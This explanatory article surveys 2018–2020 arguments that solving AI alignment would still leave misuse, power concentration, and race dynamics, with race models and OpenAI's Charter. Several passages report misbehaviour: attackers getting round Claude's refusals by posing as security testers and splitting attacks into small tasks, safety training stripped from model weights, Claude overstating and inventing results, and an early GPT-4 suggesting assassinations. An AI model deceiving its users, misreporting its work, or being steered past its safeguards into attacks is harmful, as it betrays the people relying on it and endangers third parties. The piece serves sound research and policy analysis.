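# What Solving Technical AI Alignment Would Leave Unsolved: The Arguments of 2018–2020

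## Before 2018: what "solved" means and what it leaves open

Technical AI alignment is research on making an AI system pursue what its makers mean it to pursue. Alignment is a problem because engineers train modern AI systems instead of writing out their behaviour line by line. Training often works by rewarding results the engineers like, and it can reward the wrong thing. For example, a system learning to play a simulated game may score points by exploiting a bug in the simulator. Between 2018 and 2020, a small group of researchers in AI safety, AI governance and philosophy argued that success in this research would still leave serious dangers. They pointed to deliberate misuse, concentrated power, careless races to develop AI, war, bad human judgement and benefits that reach only a few people. The strength of their case depends on what counts as success, and people in the field have used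 "alignment" in several ways.

In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, defined what researchers now call intent alignment. An AI is aligned with its operator, the person or organisation whose instructions it follows, if it is trying to do what the operator wants. Christiano used the example of an assistant that buys a man apples because it believes he likes them, when he would have preferred oranges. The assistant is aligned because it is trying to buy what he wants. Knowing his tastes better would make it a better assistant, but no more aligned. If the assistant had instead learned to seek good customer ratings, and hid the fact that the shop had no milk to avoid losing a star, its makers would have an alignment problem, because it would be pursuing something other than his shopping.

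The man may also want rat poison to kill his neighbour's dog. An assistant that understands this and buys the poison is still intent-aligned.

Other researchers defined alignment differently. Jan Leike and colleagues, in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), asked how to create agents that behave in accordance with the user's intentions and achieve them robustly. By that standard, the apples are a small failure. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, had earlier called any smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals, which seems to rule out the poison.

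How much a solution to alignment would leave unsolved depends partly on how alignment is defined. If it includes working out what is good for people and building an AI that pursues it, then very little lies outside alignment, and the claim that alignment is not enough is nearly false by definition. Christiano deliberately chose a narrower definition. He wanted one name for the problem of getting an AI to try to do what its operator wants, so that people could discuss it apart from problems such as understanding what humans want. Some problems therefore fall outside alignment only because he defined it narrowly, but the dangers are equally large under any definition.

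### Control and politics in 2017

The distinction between making AI controllable and making its use beneficial is older than Christiano's definition. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, drew it in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, a paper about whether AI developers should publish their code and ideas. An early version circulated as an institute report (Bostrom 2016), and *Global Policy* published the paper in 2017. Bostrom named two "paramount problems" that come with AI at or above the human level. The control problem is how to design AI systems so that "they do what their designers intend". The political problem is how to get the people and institutions that such AI empowers to use it for the common good. The political problem more or less begins once the control problem is solved, because an AI that does not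 do what its owners intend does not empower them.

Openness in AI development is bad for control because it narrows the gap between the leading developer and the next one. In a January 2017 talk, *Interactions between the AI Control Problem and the Governance Problem*, Bostrom guessed that the leader would be a couple of years ahead if developers share little, a few months ahead if they share a lot, and not ahead at all in the limit of full openness. Suppose that building and testing the control mechanism takes six months after the rest of the AI is finished. A developer two years ahead can stop to do that work, but one three months ahead who stops may lose the lead to someone less careful. Similarly, if a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, a developer with a short lead may be overtaken if it uses the safe one.

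Openness looks better at first for the political problem, since one developer would find it harder to monopolise the benefits. Bostrom quoted Elon Musk, a founder of OpenAI, who said in 2015 that the best defence against the misuse of AI was to empower as many people as possible. Safety researchers were already divided over this. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, thought people were justified in fearing that a few people would hold the power to create artificial general intelligence (AI as broadly capable as a person) and to choose its values. But Bostrom also saw that openness makes a "singleton" less likely, his word for a world with one coordinated decision-making agency at the top. He worried that without one, nobody might be able to stop a cheap weapon against which there is no defence, or a population explosion of digital workers whose welfare no single country can protect.

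Bostrom made the point more starkly in his 2017 talk. He told his audience that the way to improve the odds of a good outcome was to solve intelligence, scalable control and the AI governance problem. He listed eleven research topics under the technical agendas, but the slide for the governance problem has only a title and three dots. He then gave three suppositions, any one of which could bring "doom" once nobody has a lead. Two concern control. Safety might take extra work after the AI is complete, or safe operation might at first reduce performance. The third, which he called the vulnerable world hypothesis, is that at some level of technology any small group of reasonably competent people could destroy the world. This danger does not depend on a malfunctioning AI, so it would remain after alignment is solved.

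Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale and FHI, gave the political side a name and a research programme. In slides for the 2017 NIPS machine-learning conference, *Governing the AI Revolution*, he defined the AI governance problem as that of devising the global norms, policies and institutions that best ensure "the beneficial development and use of advanced AI". The word "development" makes this wider than Bostrom's political problem, because governance in Dafoe's sense also has to see to it that the technical work gets done. He listed six extreme challenges that near-term AI might bring:

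- mass loss of jobs, with inequality
- AI oligopolies
- surveillance and control of populations
- threats to nuclear stability
- military advantage
- accidents and other emergent risks

Only the last is mainly about systems that go wrong. The others can arise while every system does what its owner asks.

These are definitions and lists, and neither man tried to estimate how likely the dangers were. Bostrom expected faster AI progress to do more good than harm in the short and medium run, and he treated military uses and social control as matters for policymakers to monitor.

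### Three senses of "solved"

The 2017 definitions do not specify how far a solution must reach, so this reference uses three labels of its own. Alignment is *solved as a method* when a known technique yields intent-aligned AI, whether or not everyone uses it. It is *solved in practice* when every deployed powerful AI is intent-aligned with its operator. It is *solved for humanity* when powerful AI pursues what is good for people in general, and not only what its operator wants.

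Suppose a dictator has the only powerful AI in the world, and it obeys him perfectly. When he asks, it tells him who is likely to organise a protest next year, and it runs the cameras, the police rosters and the censorship. Alignment is solved as a method, because somebody evidently knows how to build an intent-aligned AI. It is also solved in practice, because every powerful AI in use is trying to do what its operator wants. But it is not solved for humanity, because the result is a disaster for the people under surveillance.

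An AI that refused to name the protesters would do better by people in general, but it would be less aligned by Christiano's definition. Solving the problem for humanity can therefore require something other than putting alignment methods into practice. It may take AI systems that sometimes defy their operators, or better operators, which no technical method can supply.

In a 2019 talk, Christiano divided the task of making AI go well into alignment, competence and coping with the impacts of AI. Competence covers the honest mistakes of a well-motivated system, and coping with impacts covers most of what people call AI policy. Rohin Shah, a doctoral student at Berkeley, summarised the talk in his newsletter (*Separating beneficial AI into competence, alignment, and coping with impacts*, 2019) and noted that policy can also help developers pay the "alignment tax", the extra cost of making an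 AI safe. If alignment were solved as a method but not in practice, the usual reason would be that developers had not paid this tax. A dictator whose AI is aligned with him has paid it, so the harm to his subjects falls under coping with impacts.

### What "necessary but not sufficient" claims

The slogan that alignment is necessary but not sufficient combines two claims that need different kinds of support. The first is that AI will not go well unless alignment succeeds, and the second is that AI could still go badly even if alignment succeeds.

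One credible story is enough to show that alignment is not sufficient. The dictator's story shows this for alignment solved as a method or in practice, but not for alignment solved for humanity, because an AI aligned in that sense would by definition not serve him in this way. Anyone who claims that a problem would remain after alignment is solved therefore needs to say which sense of "solved" they mean.

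It is harder to show that alignment is necessary for a good future, because the argument has to cover every good future and not just one bad one. A doubter could describe a future in which nobody builds powerful AI, or one in which people lock an unaligned system away so securely that it can do no harm, which Christiano would call control and not alignment. Stories about misuse and tyranny have no bearing on whether either future is possible.

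Christiano accepted most of the slogan. In a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast on AI risk research, he estimated that a maximal failure of alignment would cause close to a 100% loss, though he "wouldn't go all the way to 100", and he allowed that AI could go poorly in other ways. On that estimate, alignment is almost, but not strictly, necessary. This is one researcher's estimate, given in conversation, and he had thought mostly about the alignment part.

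Saying that alignment is necessary but not sufficient also doesn't rank the problems. To use invented numbers, misalignment might carry a 30% chance of catastrophe and everything else together 1%, or the reverse. Alignment could be necessary but not sufficient in both cases, but a foundation should spend its money quite differently in each. Some researchers of the period agreed that all the other problems would remain and still held that alignment must come first.

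The claim that solving alignment is not sufficient for a good future can be trivially true, since hardly anything is sufficient, including a cure for malaria. The claim is worth making only if AI creates the remaining danger or makes it worse, and if aligned AI would not itself remove that danger. Much of the disagreement is about the second condition. Obedient and capable AI might design defences, check compliance with treaties or warn a government against a foolish war. Shah hoped that well-motivated systems would consult people before taking unusual and irreversible actions. But such help goes to whoever operates the AI, including a dictator who is himself the danger.

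Dafoe made an even bolder claim for institutions. In *AI Governance* (2018), a research agenda he first drafted in July 2017, he wrote that building the right institutions is "plausibly close to a necessary and sufficient condition" for dealing with four catastrophic risks, one of which is misaligned AI. He distinguished AI safety, which deals with how people build AI, from governance, which deals with the institutions and contexts in which they build and use it. His claim is compatible with the slogan about alignment if good institutions would ensure that someone solves alignment, or would stop anyone from building dangerous systems until then.

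It does depend on how hard the technical problem is, which Dafoe's 2017 slides left open. The possible answers ranged from "not that hard", through an extra 10% to 1,000% on development costs, to "near impossible", like a moon landing without a single test launch. One answer was that safety is manageable given two years with the finished system and almost impossible without them. If that is right, institutions could secure the two years and technical work would then make the system safe. If safety is near impossible, the only institutions that would suffice are ones that can hold the whole world back, which would be much harder to achieve than the phrase "the right institutions" suggests.

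### Who was writing

A few dozen people produced nearly all of this work, at Oxford, OpenAI and Berkeley and on forums such as LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. One forum post, *Long term AI policy strategy research and implementation*, estimated that perhaps 20 to 50 researchers worked full time on technical AI safety and described policy work as even more neglected. Bostrom's colleagues at Oxford's FHI included Dafoe, whom 80,000 Hours' *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* introduced as director of the institute's Center for the Governance of AI, and Miles Brundage, who wrote 80,000 Hours' *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*. Christiano had ties to all three institutions. Bergal (2019), in *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems*, listed him as a member of OpenAI's safety team, a research associate at FHI and a recent Berkeley graduate.

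They also read one another's drafts. Bostrom, Dafoe and Carrick Flynn co-wrote *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2018), whose first version dates from 2016. Dafoe thanks 39 people in his agenda, including Bostrom, Brundage, Leike and Dario Amodei, later a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. When several of these writers name the same leftover problem, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers would be.

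## February 2018: deliberate harm by people whose AI obeys them

In February 2018, nine months before Christiano published his definition of alignment, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) described what criminals, terrorists and governments could do with AI that works. The paper built on a workshop at Oxford a year earlier of specialists in AI safety, drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism. Its 26 authors included Dafoe, Flynn and Dario Amodei, alongside researchers from Cambridge, OpenAI and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group.

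"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" counted as malicious any practice intended to compromise the security of a person, a group or a society, and it considered only technology that already existed or seemed plausible within five years. It described AI safety research as dealing with unintended harm. Because it studied only intended harm, it left out harm without a culprit, which other writers took up in 2019 and 2020.

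### What AI adds to an attack

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* gives the growth of AI use in general as one reason to expect more malicious use. Criminals also use electricity and computer networks, so a stronger claim requires showing that AI changes what an attacker can do.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* starts with the cost of labour. An AI system is efficient if it does a task more quickly or cheaply than a person could, and scalable if more computing power or more copies let it do the task many more times. Software also spreads fast, and in 2018 other researchers could reproduce many new algorithms within days or weeks. Efficiency and easy copying let more people carry out an attack, while scalability lets those who already could do so more often. When each attempt costs little, attackers also have reason to target victims who were not worth the effort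 before.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* uses spear phishing as its main example. In spear phishing, an attacker poses as someone's friend or colleague to get money or information from them. It works better than mass fraud, but someone has to pick the victim, study their contacts and write a plausible message, so attackers have had to choose between a few good attempts and many bad ones. AI that does the research and writing weakens that trade-off, and the attacker may no longer need to speak the victim's language.

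Some attacks would be new, because AI can do things that people cannot. No team of pilots could steer every drone in a large swarm, and few people can imitate a stranger's voice convincingly. AI systems also have weaknesses that people lack. If an attacker changes a few pixels in the image of a stop sign, a self-driving car may mistake it for something else, which could cause a crash.

The report also predicted that attacks would become harder to trace and perhaps easier to commit. A killer who sends an autonomous weapon does not have to be at the scene or look at the victim. Military drone operators still have to watch their targets, and they often develop post-traumatic stress, so removing the need to watch might make some people more willing to kill.

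*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* sorts the threats into digital, physical and political security and gives short scenarios for each. In a digital scenario, a criminal gang uses AI to find software flaws and locks tens of millions of people out of their phones and laptops until they pay. In a physical one, a cleaning robot follows a ministry's own robots indoors and explodes beside the finance minister. In a political one, the police arrest a man at work because a prediction system has flagged his plans for a protest. Its authors knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI, although 62% of those surveyed at Black Hat, a security conference, expected one within a year.

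### Why better alignment helps a bad operator

Success in alignment research would reduce only some of these threats. Research on making AI reliably do what people intend might prevent a car from misreading a stop sign, since its owner doesn't want that. But attackers also want AI that tries to do what they want, because a drone swarm that attacks the wrong crowd or a phishing system that ignores its instructions is less useful to them.

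Brundage and colleagues noticed this but gave it only a few sentences. They wrote that research that increases people's control over AI appears to be "inherently dual-use", meaning that it can serve good or bad ends. In their conclusion they imagined powerful systems with a "just add your own goals" property, which need little expertise to run and can do great damage in the wrong hands. Neither passage mentions alignment, but an intent-aligned AI nearly fits that description.

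Five years later, *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023), co-written by one of the same people, stated the problem more fully and called it the bad principal problem. The principal is the person or organisation an AI is aligned with. If the principal means harm, alignment helps in two ways. It makes the AI more useful, and it makes the AI less likely to cause an accident that also hurts the principal, so fear of such accidents no longer holds the principal back.

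Like the dictator's story, this argument shows that solving alignment is not enough, either as a method or in practice, because criminals can use the method and can be operators themselves.

The argument doesn't show that alignment research does more harm than good. Guest and colleagues thought it could backfire in three other ways, none of which needs a villain:

- It can speed up the development of more capable AI, because a model that follows instructions sells better and pays for the next one.
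- It can make a system look safer than it is.
- It can make a system just safe enough for the developer to profit from releasing it, while the risk to everyone else is still too high. A less reliable version would have stayed in the laboratory.

They still judged that institutions could manage these problems and that support for alignment would be highly beneficial. They advised governments and foundations to concentrate their research funding on work that reduces large-scale risks, because companies will pay to make AI more useful anyway.

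### Training models to refuse

One reply is that developers can train their models to refuse harmful requests. A commercial chatbot is shaped by both the user who types the request and the developer who trained it. Guest and colleagues defined alignment by the developer's intentions. By that definition, refusing to help a user build a biological weapon makes a chatbot more aligned. They quoted a tester of an early version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had so far trained only to be helpful. When he posed as a radical opponent of AI, it suggested assassinating leaders of the field and named them. OpenAI later trained the model to be harmless as well. The early version was arguably better aligned with the tester but more dangerous to everyone else.

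In this reference's terms, refusal training changes who the operator is. The user still gives instructions, but the developer decides which ones the model will follow. This protects the public from a malicious user but not from a malicious developer. It also raises the questions of who should set the limits and what would stop company insiders or rulers from using the AI to take power.

Refusal training also works only while the developer keeps control of the model. Anyone with a copy of the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can train it further. Guest and colleagues cited 2023 research showing that a few hundred dollars and consumer computers were enough to remove most of the safety training from a large language model. They therefore wanted tight security for the most powerful models' weights and considered limits on publishing them. The public could still use these models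 through a website, where the developer can watch for misuse. In 2018, Brundage and colleagues had suggested studying this kind of central access, but warned that well-resourced attackers could use espionage to get the code.

Even a model that is perfectly loyal to its developer may lack information about who is using it and why. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that a group was using its model, Claude, to break into other organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic had trained Claude extensively to avoid harmful behaviour, so the attackers claimed to work for legitimate security firms that were testing their clients' defences. Their software also divided each attack into small technical jobs that individually looked harmless. A model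 that accepts such a story is mistaken about the facts. In Christiano's scheme, that is a failure of competence, and solving intent alignment would not by itself prevent it.

### Cyberattacks in 2025 and 2026

The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, among them technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing code to exploit it and using that code, while people spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* had predicted this kind of labour saving in 2018.

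Claude frequently overstated what it had found and sometimes invented results, such as login details that didn't work. The attackers had to check its claims, so a more truthful model would have been more useful to them. Anthropic considered these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

All of these figures come from Anthropic, which sells Claude. The company could see only what passed through the model, and it inferred the AI's share of the work from the volume and pattern of requests. Nobody knows how many intrusions the same group would have managed without AI.

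Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), which covers operations disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, reports the same approach in every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals. One group, which Anthropic linked to Russian espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Whenever security software detected one of its malicious programs, AI agents rewrote the program until it escaped detection. Another group, which Anthropic suspected of belonging to the extortion collective ShinyHunters, broke into a software provider and took data from about 200 of its customers.

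Less skilled criminals also benefited, as the 2018 paper predicted. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes someone with only basic coding skills who sold AI-written ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until they pay. Of the 832 accounts Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, 67.3% had used AI to write malware or other attack tools, according to *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

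The 2018 report also predicted that attacks would become harder to attribute. By 2026, Anthropic no longer considered an attack's sophistication a reliable clue to who was behind it. Requiring people to use AI through a central provider did not always identify them either. One attacker used an AI access key stolen from a victim to run further attacks for about three weeks, so the activity would have appeared to come from a legitimate customer.

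There are also cases in the other two domains. In September 2026, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* that people had attempted to use Claude for weapons software, influence campaigns and state surveillance. Some of the surveillance systems were meant to identify and monitor dissidents, which is close to the 2018 scenario of the arrested protester.

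Anthropic says it chose these cases because they were notable and new, and that they are not typical of misuse. They also include only people it caught. The 2018 forecast covered the five years to early 2023, and Anthropic believes the 2025 campaign was the first documented cyberattack that AI carried out at scale with little human intervention. For this kind of attack, the forecast was more accurate about the direction than about the timing.

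AI that obeys its operators can also help defenders. Anthropic used Claude to analyse the data from the 2025 campaign, and it argues that the abilities that make the model useful to attackers also make it crucial for defence. Brundage and colleagues expected large companies and governments to protect themselves first, while small firms, poorer states and individuals would depend on defences that someone else built into their software or sold cheaply. The paper did not decide whether attackers or defenders would gain more in the end. Anthropic's reports can't settle this, because they describe attacks and don't count those that better defences prevented. The outlook is worse for surveillance, since Brundage and colleagues noted that AI for detecting crime would not help prevent abuses by authoritarian governments, which would be operating it themselves.

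### Novices in a biology laboratory

The 2018 paper's discussion of physical attacks is mainly about drones and other robots. Governments and AI companies have since become more worried that chatbots will help unskilled people make dangerous viruses. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI gives beginners the necessary laboratory skills.

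The study had 153 participants with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, who were assigned at random to two groups. Seventy-six could use the internet but not AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous content. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had no instructions and had to work out which materials to ask for.

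Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). AI users succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. They also got further through most of the individual steps. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

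This is weak evidence that AI expands the set of people who could make a biological weapon, at least for beginners using 2025 models. But so few people finished that the trial could have missed a large effect. For the core tasks, the results are compatible with AI making success more than twice as likely, or less than half as likely. The trial did not include trained biologists, who might get more from the same models, and newer models may make fewer mistakes.

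### Persuasion

Evidence is stronger for the 2018 expectation that AI would help people influence others. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people, comparing AI systems with ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world-championship debaters. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, even though the experts chose their issues, researched them in advance, practised for hours and could win £1,000 bonuses.

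The advantage seems to have come from speed and volume. AI could produce more information than a person, and do it quickly, and coached experts tied with an AI restricted to human speed and message length. "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" had predicted in 2018 that AI would gain from these properties. In the final experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as canvassers from a British fundraising firm at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children.

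These experiments did not depend on a misaligned AI. Raising money for a children's charity is a good use of persuasion, but a fraudster or a government could give a similar system a different aim, unless its developer had trained it to refuse reliably. Brundage and colleagues thought it would probably be harder to protect people from manipulation than computers from hacking. The experiments measured persuasion in written conversations, though, and someone spreading propaganda would first have to get people to start one.

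## 2018–2019: racing to deploy when a safe method exists

A company that means no harm and knows how to build a safe AI system may still release an unsafe one, because the safe one takes longer and a rival is close behind. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a short mathematical model of this situation. The paper began as an FHI report and appeared in *AI & Society* in 2016. Dafoe's agenda and a 2019 paper by three OpenAI researchers drew on it.

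### A leader and a follower

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability *s*, giving the winner a payoff of 1. Otherwise the AI causes a disaster, and everyone gets 0.

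The model also includes enmity, *e*, which measures how much a team minds losing. A team that loses to a rival whose AI works gets a payoff of 1 − *e*. At *e* = 0 it does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose two teams each know both teams' capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by choosing a safety level just below *s* − Δ. Overtaking is worth about *s* − Δ to the follower, the chance that its own AI works. Staying behind is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, because the leader's AI works with probability *s* and the follower gets 1 − *e* when it does. The follower gains by overtaking only if *s* − Δ is more than (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.

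The leader wants as much safety as it can have without being overtaken, so it chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* is greater than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula, with the follower's reasoning in words. For a lead of 0.2, it produces these results:

| Enmity | Leader's safety level | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

In the middle row, if the leader tried a safety level of 0.8, the follower could win with a level just under 0.6, and it would prefer that to the 0.48 it gets by staying behind. If the leader chooses 0.5, overtaking and staying behind are both worth 0.3 to the follower, so it has no reason to overtake. The leader wins the race in every row, and it takes risks only because the follower could otherwise overtake it.

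In the model, a leader can take more precautions when its lead is larger and fewer when the teams are more hostile to each other. The percentages are not forecasts, because nobody knows how to measure hostility or how to put a company's lead and its precautions on one scale.

### What the teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also considered teams that know less. In one version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, only that capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and a maximum, µ. If a team reduces its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, and winning is worth *es* more than losing. But with *n* teams, there is a one in *n* chance that the team would have won anyway, in which case it has only made its own AI more dangerous. The expected gain and loss balance at *s* = µ/(*en*). In another version, each team knows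 its own capability but not the others'.

With *e* = 1 and µ = 2, the paper's formulas give the following risks of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Knowing more about capabilities generally makes the race more dangerous, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks when it is weak, and weak teams seldom win. But a leader that knows a rival is close behind takes large risks however strong it is. When enmity and µ are both low, full knowledge can be safer than knowing only one's own capability, but the race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own.

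Adding teams usually makes things worse too, except when teams know only their own capabilities and µ is high. In that case, having more teams makes a weak team less likely to win. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggested merging teams, and reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries and agreeing on common aims. They also noted a conflict in their advice, since teams that keep their capabilities secret may find it harder to trust one another.

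### When the safe method is too slow

The model does not specify what kind of disaster a careless team causes. If the disaster is a misaligned AI, then finding a method for alignment changes how much capability a team must give up to be safe. In the model, complete safety requires giving up one unit of capability. If it required giving up *k* units instead, the same derivation would give the leader a safety level of Δ/(*ke*).

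If the method does not set a team back, the danger disappears, because no team gains anything by leaving it out. If it sets a team back by *k*, the leader will choose complete safety only when *k* is no more than Δ/*e*. For bitter enemies, with *e* = 1, the setback must be no larger than the lead. A leader that is 0.2 ahead and whose method would set it back 0.5 will use only part of the method, and the risk of disaster is 60%. Less hostile teams will accept a larger setback. At *e* = 0.4, the limit for the same leader rises to 0.5, so it uses the whole method.

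This adds enmity to Bostrom's example, in which safety work takes six months and the leading developer is only three months ahead. It shows how racing can remain dangerous after alignment is solved as a method, because the leading company cannot use the method without losing its lead. Racing does not pose the same danger if alignment is solved in practice, since every developer has then already applied the method. Competition might still create other dangers by leading companies to neglect security or give up other things they value.

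Racing is a weaker objection than misuse, because an easier alignment method reduces the pressure to cut corners but does nothing to stop a criminal. Armstrong and colleagues thought that the technology largely determines how much a team gains by taking risks, so people could do little to change it. Their best suggestion was to direct research towards approaches where recklessness brings little advantage, and lowering the alignment tax is research of that kind. Customers will pay for systems that follow instructions, so the tax comes from what they don't see, such as months of testing or a decision not to release a finished system.

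### Race talk and Dafoe's questions

A team in the model reacts to what it believes about its rivals, so talk of a race might do damage by itself. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh examined this risk in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), which shared the best-paper award at a new conference on AI, ethics and society. They saw the language of a race spreading beyond military circles. Some of this language reflected real changes, as companies competed for a small pool of researchers and China announced ambitions to lead the world in AI. They assessed the risks of such talk separately from those of an actual race, and found that both might encourage people to cut corners on safety and governance, or make conflict more likely.

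The story has since become more common. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on later research with Ó hÉigeartaigh, describes large technology firms promoting a race with China in newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. The investor Marc Andreessen used the story to argue against safety regulation, calling Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI. In the model's terms, such an argument raises *e* by making a rival's success look as bad as a disaster. A leader whose rivals think this way has to give up more safety to stay ahead.

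Dafoe's 2018 agenda has a section on race dynamics. He defined a technology race by the large gains from being ahead of others, which give competitors strong reasons to sacrifice safety, transparency, accountability and democracy for speed. He thought it plausible that safety and alignment require little more than a high degree of caution before deployment. If so, a race threatens the main requirement for safety, because it puts cautious developers at a disadvantage.

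Most of the section consists of questions, including one about the 2013 model's main result, that races are more dangerous when the leader's margin is small. Dafoe called this plausible and important but asked whether it is robust, pointing to an economic model in which competition is fiercest when the racers are far apart. If close races are more dangerous, he thought it arguably preferable for leading developers to keep their methods from spreading. The case for secrecy would be weaker if that assumption is wrong.

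Dafoe also guessed when states would cooperate. It helps if they see much to gain, trust each other and agree on what compliance means. It also helps if each can check the other's compliance quickly and publicly, would lose little if the other cheated, and has little to gain by cheating itself. He thought AI looked worse than other fields on all but the first two of these conditions. But states might come to see the danger of unrestricted racing as existential, and relations between China and the West were fairly cooperative by the standards of past arms races. New technical tools might also make checking easier. He recommended an international agency that would set safety standards, so that everyone would know what counts as compliance, and he considered this almost certainly worthwhile and feasible. Stronger versions could verify compliance, enforce it, or take control of the dangerous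 technology, as some people proposed for atomic energy in the 1940s.

### OpenAI's promise to assist a rival

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI said it was concerned that late-stage AGI development could become a race without time for safety precautions. It committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

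In the two-team model, this would remove the danger, because a follower who joins the leader is no longer a threat and the leader can take its time. With more teams, the leader's margin becomes its distance from the next team still racing. Joining the leader is close to the mergers that Armstrong and colleagues recommended.

The promise's weakness is that OpenAI decides whether the rival qualifies. Two companies that each consider themselves the more careful could both make this promise and never have to keep it. The Charter also committed OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, on the grounds that policy work and safety advocacy alone would not give it enough influence. So OpenAI would remain a close competitor until the promise took effect, and close competition makes the race dangerous.

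OpenAI appears never to have invoked the promise. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) described Anthropic as currently winning the AI race, and Anthropic has always presented itself as a careful developer. But the promise applies only if OpenAI judges a rival to be both trustworthy and close to AGI.

OpenAI's commitment has also become less prominent. The company published new principles in April 2026 that, according to index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*, no longer mention stepping aside for a rival and imply that OpenAI will put staying competitive first if necessary. The promise was still in the Charter in June 2026, so OpenAI had not formally withdrawn it. The campaign group Not For Private Gain compared versions of OpenAI's corporate restructuring in its *November update*. It listed the commitment as lost by default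 in one version, but as surviving with the rest of the Charter in another that came with 20 requirements and oversight by attorneys general.

### What would make companies cooperate

OpenAI's promise concerned the last stage of a race, but in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all of whom worked at OpenAI, asked how companies could avoid cutting corners long before that. They thought many AI companies would prefer to develop their systems more safely than competition allows. This makes careless development a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all were careful, but each company expects to do better by being careless.

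They modeled the choice as a simple game between two companies. Let *a* be what a company gets if both are careful, *b* if only it is careful, *c* if only it is careless, and *d* if both are careless. If *p* is the chance that the other company will be careful, then being careful is the better choice when *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* is greater than *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

As an invented example, let *a* be 16, *b* 0, *c* 20 and *d* 6. If a company thinks its rival will be careful with probability *p*, being careful is worth 16*p* to it and being careless is worth 14*p* + 6, which is more for any possible *p*. Trust doesn't help, because even a company that is certain its rival will be careful does better by being careless. Now suppose a regulator fines every careless company 5. Being careless is then worth 14*p* + 1, and a company should be careful if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to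 be careful too. If the fine is 6, a company should be careful if it thinks there is any chance that its rival will be.

Askell and colleagues drew five conditions from this inequality. Cooperation becomes more likely when companies trust each other more, gain more from being careful together, lose less if they alone are careful, gain less by cheating, and lose more if everyone is careless. They stressed that cooperating on safety doesn't require companies to stop competing on research or products.

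They also explained why drug companies, which also profit from reaching the market early, don't usually race to the bottom on safety. Regulation, liability and customers' reactions have raised the minimum level of safety to one that most people accept. AI lacked much of this pressure in 2019. Customers could not judge how safe a complex system was, regulators understood it poorly, and many of the people it could harm were neither customers nor employees.

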